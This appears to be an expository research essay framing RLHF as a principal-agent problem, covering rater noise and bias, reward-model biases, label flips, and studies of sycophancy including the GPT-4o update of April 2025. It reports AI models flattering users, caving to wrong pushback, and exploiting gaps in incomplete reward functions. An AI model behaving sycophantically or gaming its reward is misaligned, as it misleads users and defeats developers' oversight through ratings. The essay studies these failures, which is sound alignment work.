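# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a principal-agent problem: equilibria and error floors when the rater errs

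## The players and the training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters compare or score the model's responses, the developer fits a second model to predict those judgements, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its responses get higher predicted scores. The method took its present form in 2017. It has become the predominant way of aligning large language models with what people want, according to Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026).

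Raters make mistakes, and the model that predicts their judgements is trained only on those judgements. Economists have studied a similar problem for half a century as the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on the work of another (the agent) but cannot fully observe or specify that work. Treating RLHF in these terms makes the worry that a model will learn to please its raters more precise. One can ask which behaviour is stable when the ratings are biased, and how much error remains however many ratings the developer collects.

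### From ratings to a policy

The model under training is called the *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. It gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution over responses $y$. Training usually begins with a policy $\pi_0$ that has already learned to write from a large body of text and a smaller set of example answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides what follows into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy.

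The feedback often comes as comparisons, because people find it hard to put a meaningful number on a paragraph and much easier to say which of two paragraphs is better. The developer samples two responses to the same prompt and a rater picks one. Getting from picks to numbers takes a theory of how people pick, and the standard one is the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

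$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(c\,[\,r(x,y) - r(x,y')\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $c$ is the rater's precision, which most papers set to 1. With $c = 1$, the rater is equally likely to choose either response when the reward gap is 0, and picks the better one 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3. A more precise rater with $c = 2$ picks the better response 88% of the time at a gap of 1. Economists call the same formula the logit model of consumer choice.

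Bradley-Terry raters err most often when two responses are nearly equal, and they favour the better one on average. These random errors average out over many ratings, but the formula has no term for a consistent lean towards the worse response, which would not average out. The formula also puts all responses on a single scale, so no assignment of rewards can reproduce a cyclic preference, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites observations of such cycles in people.

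The *reward model* $\hat r$ is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The developer sets its parameters so as to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response that the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. For a single pair the solution is explicit. Suppose a share $p$ of raters choose $y$, and let $d$ be the fitted gap. The average loss is $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$, its derivative is $\sigma(d) - p$, and so the minimum lies at $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Seventy-three votes in a hundred give a gap of 0.99. The score gap is the vote share on another scale. Responses that no one compared get scores too, and those are extrapolations.

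Comparisons reveal only the product of the rater's precision and the reward gap, so a careless rater facing a large difference looks the same as a careful rater facing a small one. They also give no information about the absolute level of the rewards. Rawat shows this with a toy problem about keeping or replacing an engine. The two actions have rewards of 1 and −0.5, but the rewards recovered from the optimised policy are 0.24 and −1.26. Both are 0.76 lower, so the gap is still 1.5 and the choice probabilities are unchanged.

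In the last step, a policy that simply chased the highest score would drift away from the kind of text the raters judged, into regions where $\hat r$ is unreliable. The developer therefore maximises the score minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

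The best policy has a closed form. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$. Put this into $J$, and the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, $J$ reaches its maximum exactly at $\pi = \pi^*$. Ideal training thus multiplies the starting policy's probability of each response by exp(reward/$\beta$), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

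*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the starting policy answers a question about politics with a slant 90% of the time and neutrally 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. With $\beta = 1$ and the user's exact values as the reward, the probability of the neutral answer rises only to 23%. The same formula gives 45% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 86% at $\beta = 0.25$. The starting policy therefore affects the result even when the reward contains no error.

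Real training runs only approximate $\pi^*$. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, the usual choices according to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), sample responses, score them, and adjust the policy's parameters to make the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, inverts the closed form to calculate reward differences from the policy's probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model. Casper and colleagues note that in practice developers repeat the whole cycle, using the new policy's responses in the next round of ratings.

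### Principals, agents and equilibria

The standard theory sorts principal-agent problems by what the principal lacks. In *hidden action*, or moral hazard, the principal cannot see whether the agent's conduct serves her, as when a project manager works mostly without supervision. In *hidden information*, or adverse selection, she cannot judge what she is getting before she commits, as when she buys a used car. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both examples. An *incomplete contract* does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. For example, a building contract may specify a roof tile but not what to do if the maker stops producing it.

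In this theory, whether the agent serves the principal depends mainly on what each of them knows. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that in the idealised economic model a fully informed principal can write a contract that gets the agent to serve her even when their goals differ. Conversely, an agent who shares her incentives can still act against her wishes if either of them lacks information.

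In game theory, a player's *best response* is the choice that serves it best given what the others do. If everyone else drives on the left, a driver's best response is to drive on the left too. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player is at a best response at once, as when all traffic keeps left and no single driver gains by switching sides. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits first and a follower responds to what it sees, so the leader can choose with the follower's response in mind. For example, a firm posts its commission rates, and its salespeople then decide which products to push.

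Contract design is a Stackelberg game, and Wang and colleagues map it onto RLHF. In the textbook version, the principal posts a schedule that pays between 0 and some cap $B$ for each outcome, and the agent then picks the best action for itself under that schedule. In their version, the agent is the policy, its action is the choice of a probability distribution over responses, the outcome is the response, and the schedule is the reward model. The policy's best response to the reward model is the $\pi^*$ above.

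In this model, a leader who knows how the follower will respond can do better by setting a reward that differs from her true valuation, even if she knows that valuation exactly. In the politics example, a reward of 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one raises the neutral answer's probability from 23% to 69%, and the user's expected value from 1.23 to 1.69. Wang and colleagues prove that the best capped schedule always gives the full reward $B$ to every response above a threshold and nothing to those below, where the threshold equals the average value that the resulting policy delivers. The example meets this condition with a cap of 3, since 1.69 lies between the two answers' values of 1 and 2. The proof assumes that the user's valuation is known. If raters have misjudged which responses lie above the threshold, the same schedule gives the full reward to the wrong ones.

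### Who plays which part

RLHF involves a developer, raters, a reward model and a policy. The reward model is not a player, since the developer decides how to fit it and how to use its scores. Each of the other three can be a principal or an agent, or at least a leader or a follower, depending on which interaction a paper examines.

| Link | Principal or leader | Agent or follower | Source of the difficulty |
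|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and paid rater | Developer | Rater | The developer cannot see how carefully the rater read |
| Training rule and rater with a stake | Developer | Rater | The developer cannot see what the rater really prefers |
| Rater and policy | Rater, standing in for the developer | Policy | The rater sees only part of what the policy did |
| Reward and policy | Developer | Policy | The reward leaves out or misprices something of value |
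| Policy and refitted reward model | Policy | Reward model | The policy's responses become the next training data |

The mapping by Wang and colleagues concerns the link between reward and policy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) also model this link in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, as what they call an incomplete principal-agent problem. The user is the principal, and the reward covers only some of the attributes the user cares about.

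Work on the raters reverses the roles and treats the person who judges the policy as the agent. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often pay raters per example, which gives raters a reason to cut corners. Rawat adds that raters may be strategic or ideologically motivated, in which case the question is whether the training rule gives them a reason to report truthfully.

The order of moves varies too. Wang and colleagues have the reward model's provider move first, but they list several papers in which the policy leads and the reward model follows, including one by Makar-Limanov and colleagues from 2024. That order makes sense if the developer keeps refitting the reward model to the policy's latest outputs.

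Some models do not fit the chain. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes work by Saig and colleagues in which the agent is a company that sells generated text, and its hidden action is switching to a cheaper model. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* compares ordinary RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, in which two policies move simultaneously against each other and there is no principal.

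"Equilibrium" therefore means different things in different papers presented as game-theoretic treatments of RLHF. A proof that raters gain by exaggerating their preferences does not establish whether the policy will hide its mistakes from them.

### The reward function as an incomplete contract

The idea of treating a reward function as a contract comes from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018). They argue that a reward designer, like an employer drafting a contract, cannot foresee every situation, and that an agent optimising the written terms will exploit what they leave out. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a complete contract for a language model would need to specify a correct reward for every possible pair of prompt and response.

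Human contracts also have many gaps, yet most contracts work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to law and custom, which supply implied terms. A caterer whose contract mentions only the number of meals still knows not to serve spoiled fish. A reward function has no such implied terms, and the two proposed research on AI systems that could fill the gaps as people do. Wang and colleagues describe Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper as mostly a conceptual framework, which seems fair. In 2025, *Societal Alignment Frameworks* described the paper's specific implications for language models as underexplored.

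The reward in RLHF can also be read as an incomplete contract, but its terms come from raters' votes rather than from a drafter. Where raters compared nothing relevant, the contract has a gap in the usual sense, which the network fills by extrapolating. Where they consistently preferred the worse response, the contract has an explicit term that is wrong. Implied terms help fill gaps, but they do much less to correct a term that rewards the wrong behavior.

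### Where the analogy is weak

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, claimed that AI alignment problems and principal-agent problems have identical formal structures. Several reasons favor a weaker claim.

Unlike a salesperson studying a commission schedule, a policy in training need not work out what earns reward. The algorithm scores a batch of responses and adjusts the parameters to strengthen whatever produced the high-scoring ones. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* builds its argument on this point. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward, and argues that we should not expect this kind of training to produce one. The argument covers policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes PPO and that RLHF mostly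 uses.

The policy also doesn't need a wage. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models AI agents as maximising payment minus cost, but concedes that this partly conflates the agent with the company that sells it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that an AI agent that cared about its own finances might make the alignment problem worse. In RLHF, the reward is a number in a calculation and costs the developer nothing, so contract theory's central trade-off between stronger incentives and a larger wage bill disappears. The KL penalty somewhat resembles a cost of effort, but the developer chooses its weight, whereas an employer can't choose how tiring the work is.

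The policy has no outside option either. A textbook contract must leave the employee at least as well off as the next-best job would, and much of the theory concerns how much this condition reduces the principal's payoff. A policy cannot leave, so Wang and colleagues' optimisation problem omits this condition and requires only that the policy respond optimally to the reward.

LaCroix's 2026 paper adds that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only the objectives that people program into it. The politics example makes this less clear, because the starting policy gave slanted answers nine times in ten before it received any reward, and training had to work against that slant. Calling the slant a "value" may be a stretch, but it plays the same role in the formula for $\pi^*$ as the agent's own inclinations do in economics.

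The policy behaves as if it were a maximiser. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats descriptions of an AI's motivations as a model of its input-output behaviour, without making claims about its internal mechanisms. Similarly, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) uses its principal-agent model to measure behaviour, without attributing to the agent a utility function in the human sense.

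That is enough for much of the theory. Researchers disagree about whether trained models come to pursue reward itself, follow a set of context-dependent habits, or pursue some nearly arbitrary goal, but *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that all these views assume the motivation would produce behaviour that scores well in training. An equilibrium can then mean a resting point of training, where no change in the response probabilities would raise $J$. The constraints on information also still hold, because a reward fitted to ratings cannot distinguish what the raters could not, whatever is going on inside the policy. Treating the raters as players requires no analogy, because they are people with wages, opinions and other things to do.

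Principal-agent results that depend on pay, risk or the threat of leaving do not apply to the policy. Predictions about its behaviour on prompts unlike those in training are also unreliable, because it may no longer act as if it maximised reward.

### One prompt, two answers

For example, a user shows an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. The accurate answer points out the flaw and has a true reward of 1, while the flattering answer praises the plan and has a true reward of 0.

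Raters overrate the flattering answer, perhaps because they enjoy the praise or mistake its confidence for competence. Casper and colleagues describe models that get better ratings by sounding confident when they are wrong. Let $b$ be the amount by which raters overrate an answer, and suppose it is 1.5 for the flattering answer and 0 for the accurate one. The raters still make occasional random errors, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but their choices depend on $r + b$ instead of $r$. This sum is 1 for the accurate answer and 1.5 for the flattering one.

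The developer cares about $r$ but sees only the raters' choices, so it cannot distinguish a flattering answer worth 0 that raters overvalue by 1.5 from an honest answer worth 1.5.

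## How human ratings are distorted in practice

The rater bias of 1.5 in the business-plan example is invented. Real bias is hard to measure because nobody has a record of the true reward to subtract from the ratings. Researchers instead compare ratings with something that should agree with them, such as the same rater's score for the same item on another day or the known answer to a maths problem. This makes it fairly easy to show that ratings are unreliable, but harder to show a consistent bias in one direction, which more data would not remove.

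### Raters who contradict themselves

People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens in RLHF, especially when raters judge values rather than obvious differences in quality. A rater may have no preference at all, or may form one on the spot from whatever wording stands out. A rater may also have a firm preference based on the wrong criterion, for example by taking "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative. Consistency checks cannot catch this error, because the rater makes it every time.

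Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for near-duplicate items that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score prompts for harmfulness, both on 100-point scales. Most preference datasets are unsuitable for this analysis because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. The main figure for PRISM is 20% of 683 pairs, but a robustness check on almost 44,000 pairs gives 55%, so the PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

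None of this amounts to a bias, since someone who scores greetings at random adds only noise. Bias can show up in the group averages for PluriHarms prompts that make the same request in different words. For two prompts about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For two prompts about defeating the safety systems of a nuclear reactor, 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. A reward model fitted to such scores would learn to respond to the wording. However, there were only three such pairs, and a single researcher decided that they were equivalent. The harsher reactor prompt mentioned ignoring alarms, which some people may reasonably think makes it worse.

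Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens when a developer drops the inconsistent raters. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict the rater's scores. The more consistent raters, those with below-median ratios, gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those with above-median ratios. The paper's abstract presents this difference as the effect of filtering, but the body reports it as the gap between the two groups. If the groups are equal in size, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only half the gap, about 6.6 points.

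They also simulated small rating panels by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only consistent raters voted and 11 when only inconsistent raters did.

Unreliable raters in this dataset were also more lenient, so a developer who treats their scores as harmless noise will end up with a more permissive reward. The study cannot show that the stricter raters were right, because it has no independent measure of harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can be consistently wrong. Each theme also contains both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who tells them apart will get a higher ratio, and look less reliable, than one who scores everything about self-harm at 90. Filtering may therefore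 remove some of the more discerning raters, or replace one group's values with another's. The researchers trained no reward model on the filtered data and leave open whether filtering would produce a better one.

Carelessness probably explains some of the contradictions, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persist among raters who pass attention checks. Screening raters by background would not help much either, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio.

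### Errors that raters share

The average rating is biased only if many raters err in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could cause this. Annotation companies employ raters in large teams with the same schedules, pay and material. If that material is distressing, the raters may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort, whether or not the user needs comfort.

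Suppose that a share $p_0$ of raters would normally choose the comforting response, that strain raises the probability by $\delta$, and that a fraction $f$ of the ratings come from people under strain. The share that the developer observes is

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

With $p_0 = 0.5$, $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the comforting response wins 53% of the votes instead of 50%, and the fitted reward gap moves from 0 to $\log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12$. Collecting another million ratings under the same conditions would only measure the 53% more precisely, even if every rater judges independently.

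Correlation between raters causes a different problem. If people in the same team tend to make the same mistakes, each additional rater brings less new information. For $N$ raters in teams of $n$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the judgements of teammates, the equivalent number of independent raters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With teams of 200 and a within-team correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, a workforce of 1,000 gives about as much precision as 48 independent raters. Enlarging the teams barely helps, because a team of $n$ is equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent raters, which rises toward a limit of $1/\rho$, or 10 here. Hiring from more teams helps because one team's quirks can offset another's, but it doesn't reduce a shift that all the teams share. Correlation also makes a shared shift harder to notice. With 48 independent votes, the standard error of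 an evenly split vote is about 7 percentage points, more than twice the 3-point shift in the example.

All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measurements of their own, and they note that nobody has directly measured $\rho$ among RLHF raters. Their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive posts, and they say there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot responses. They propose an audit with five predictions. One is that a rater's preference for validating responses should grow with cumulative exposure to distressing material, which only someone with access to the companies' records can check. Another is that affected models should validate users more strongly on prompts about grief or loneliness than on neutral ones, which outsiders could test. The arithmetic shows that averaging would not remove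 a bias of this kind, but it is not known whether the bias exists.

### Biases in reward models

Reward models are easier to test than raters, because an experimenter can vary one feature of a response and see how the score changes. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models this way, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench2, a leaderboard for reward-model accuracy. They used questions with known answers, so they could tell when a higher score was a mistake.

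The test of agreement with users included only questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the right answer. When a wrong suggestion from the user was added to the prompt, the best of the five models favoured the wrong answer in 24% of cases, and the others did so in 31%, 43%, 58% and 63%. The model at 58% also favoured the user's answer 99.6% of the time when the user was right. These distortions are systematic in the strict sense, because the same reward model ranks the answers correctly until a user suggests the wrong one.

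All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Every model scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged, which is consistent with Casper and colleagues' observation that confident mistakes get good ratings. The order of the options in multiple-choice questions mattered too, with deviations of 2 to 28% across positions. The scores also correlated with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4.

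Fein and colleagues had a language model stretch correct maths answers from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model scored the long versions higher, which is the bias that earlier researchers had reported. Several newer ones tended to favour shorter answers, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Some of the bias $b$ in a learned reward may therefore come from the developer's corrections, and some from the way the network extrapolates, rather than from the raters.

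To reduce these biases, Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference in a reward model's internal activations between, for example, long and short answers, and subtracted that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases about length, hedging and position in many cases, while average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It did not work for agreement with users, because whenever the correction reduced agreement with users who were wrong, it also reduced agreement with users who were right or did some other damage. They did not train any policies on these reward models, so the study does not show how much of each bias a policy would pick up.

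### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* when it flatters users or agrees with them inappropriately, as in the business-plan example. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found this behaviour in five AI assistants. They also found, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise it, that people comparing responses were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's views. This suggested that models become sycophantic because raters like agreement, the reward model learns this preference, and the policy learns it from the reward model. Many later papers repeated this explanation without testing it against earlier stages of training.

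Two papers from 2026 test parts of it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the preference labels. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and used a language model to score how far each response agreed with the user, on a scale from 0 to 6. The model also judged whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with someone who is right is not wrong. It matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

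The three datasets have different kinds of raters. Chatbot Arena contains votes from real users on a public website, HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers acting as users, and Community Alignment contains choices by raters recruited in five countries to capture a range of values. In the table, "margin" is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

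| Dataset | More agreeable preferred | Equal | Less agreeable preferred | Margin | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Raters prefer agreement, but only modestly, and often most strongly where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won at least 62% of these comparisons. The flattering answer in the business-plan example also wins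 62% of the time, since $\sigma(1.5 - 1) = 0.62$. The bias invented for that example is therefore not absurd, but the comparison is loose because the two responses in Chatbot Arena usually came from different models, and the more agreeable one may have been better in other respects.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited only the labels and trained no model on them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) instead measured sycophancy in the models themselves. They used SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), whose developers had published intermediate versions. For each, they compared the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, the version after preference training, and the final release.

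The scores below are percentages from three benchmarks. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user pushes back. The Perez benchmark counts how often a model sides with the user's stated opinions, so a score of 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and counts responses that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

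| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
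| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were for OLMo 3. In every case the SFT version already had at least 92% of the score that the model had after preference training. That percentage somewhat overstates how much of the sycophancy came before preference training, because a model with no lean would score about 50% on the Perez benchmark. Measured from 50, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later lean after SFT, and preference training supplied more than a third of its total rise from the base model. Even so, most of the sycophancy was generally present before preference training began.

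Yang and colleagues also looked for a source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's activations that made the model more sycophantic when strengthened, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated that direction. SFT data and preference data scored about the same per example for two of the three models, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were SFT datasets.

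These results do not rule out preferences as a cause of sycophancy. The models are small, and their developers used DPO or a close relative for preference training, so the results do not cover a policy optimised against a separate reward model. The preference data also came mainly from AI judges, or from pairing a stronger model's output with a weaker one's, so the results are only indirect evidence about human ratings. Much of the SFT data came from larger commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training, which could have passed on raters' tastes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but cannot resolve it, because the companies behind those models have not published their training recipes. In all three model families, the chosen responses in the preference data also scored higher on the sycophantic direction than the rejected ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues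 found a small lean in the same direction in people's choices.

The two papers therefore conflict less than the title *Don't Blame The Preferences* might suggest. Preference data slightly favour agreement, and preference training added little to the agreement these open models had already learned from SFT. For a principal who relies on ratings, it may not matter much which stage first produced the slant. As in the politics example, training has to counteract a slant already present in the starting policy, and ratings that favour agreement even slightly will not do that.

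Pressure to agree can also come from sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge in place of human raters, using scoring rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the rules emphasised a value, and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to show such an effect, and 20 values picked at random gave results in both directions. In another experiment, they did no training and instead placed a short profile of the user before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

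### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it within days after users complained that the model had become fawning. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

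OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *expanding on sycophancy*, explaining that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it believed the update's changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the terms used here, OpenAI added a reward component with a larger $b$ and reduced the weight of the component that had opposed it.

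The episode suggests that a deployed policy can pick up a bias from feedback, since the behaviour changed noticeably after OpenAI added the new signal. But the same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, so the signal's effect cannot be isolated. OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part". Memory is a plausible contributor, given the effect of a short user profile in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Unlike most paid raters, the users giving feedback were judging responses to their own questions, about their own plans and opinions. Chatbot Arena's voters also judge responses to their own questions, and their dataset showed the strong preference for agreement on invalid moral claims.

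OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account of the episode, but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. The company went ahead because a small user trial had gone well. OpenAI measures such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward, so users who enjoyed the flattery would have raised the model's score in both the trial and the reward.

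## Which rating errors average out and which leave an error floor

Rating errors average out as the sample grows if most ratings still favor the better response, but they persist if most ratings favor the worse one. For example, a user trial ten times as large would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery too.

### Random flips

Suppose that a rater would choose the better response with probability $p$, but records the opposite choice with probability $e$. (Here $e$ is a flip rate, not the number 2.718.) The flip rate is the same for every prompt and every pair of responses. The better response then wins a share of the votes equal to

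$$q = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. If $e$ is below one half, $q$ and $p$ are on the same side of one half, so the better response still wins most of the votes, but its lead is multiplied by $1-2e$. A rater who tosses a coin on half the items instead of reading them has a flip rate of 0.25, because half the tosses match the choice the rater would have made.

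A smaller lead takes more votes to detect. The standard error of a vote share is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$ for $n$ ratings, so the number of ratings needed grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate. For a pair with a reward gap of 1, where careful raters pick the better response 73% of the time, about 19 votes put the lead two standard errors away from a tie. A flip rate of 25% raises that number to about 75, four times as many. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20 to 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. If all of that noise were random, developers would need between 2.8 and 25 times as many ratings as they would without it.

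The same factor appears in a theorem about whole policies. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved that a version of DPO that corrects for flips falls short of the best policy's reward by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters in the policy. Solving for $n$ again gives a cost proportional to $1/(1-2e)^2$, and the shortfall goes to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem covers a simple class of policies, roughly a language model in which only the last layer is trainable. It also assumes that the starting policy produces a wide enough variety of responses and that the developer knows the flip rate.

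*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how label errors affect ordinary DPO, which does not correct for them. The experimenters flipped a share of the training labels at random and compared the resulting language model with one trained on clean labels for equally long, using a separate reward model as the judge. A score of 50 would mean that the two models were equally good. DPO scored 45.9 with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5 with 30% flipped. The amount of data was fixed, so the experiment does not show whether more data would remove the drop in quality.

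### What flips do to the reward scale

If the reward model ignores the flips, more data will not remove all of the error they cause. When each vote is flipped with probability $e = 0.25$, a response that would otherwise get 90% of the votes gets 70%. The fitted reward gap falls from $\log 9 = 2.20$ to $\log(7/3) = 0.85$. Because the KL penalty stays the same, the smaller gap moves the policy less far from its starting point. If the starting policy gives the two responses equal probability and $\beta = 1$, training raises the probability of the better one to 70% instead of 90%.

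Dividing $\beta$ by 2.6 would fix this for that pair, but not for the others, because larger gaps shrink by a larger factor. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.47 and a true gap of 5 becomes 1.08. No fitted gap can exceed $\log 3 = 1.10$, however bad the worse response is, because that response always gets at least a quarter of the votes. The fitted gap between a good answer and a dangerous one is therefore only slightly bigger than the gap between a good answer and a poor one.

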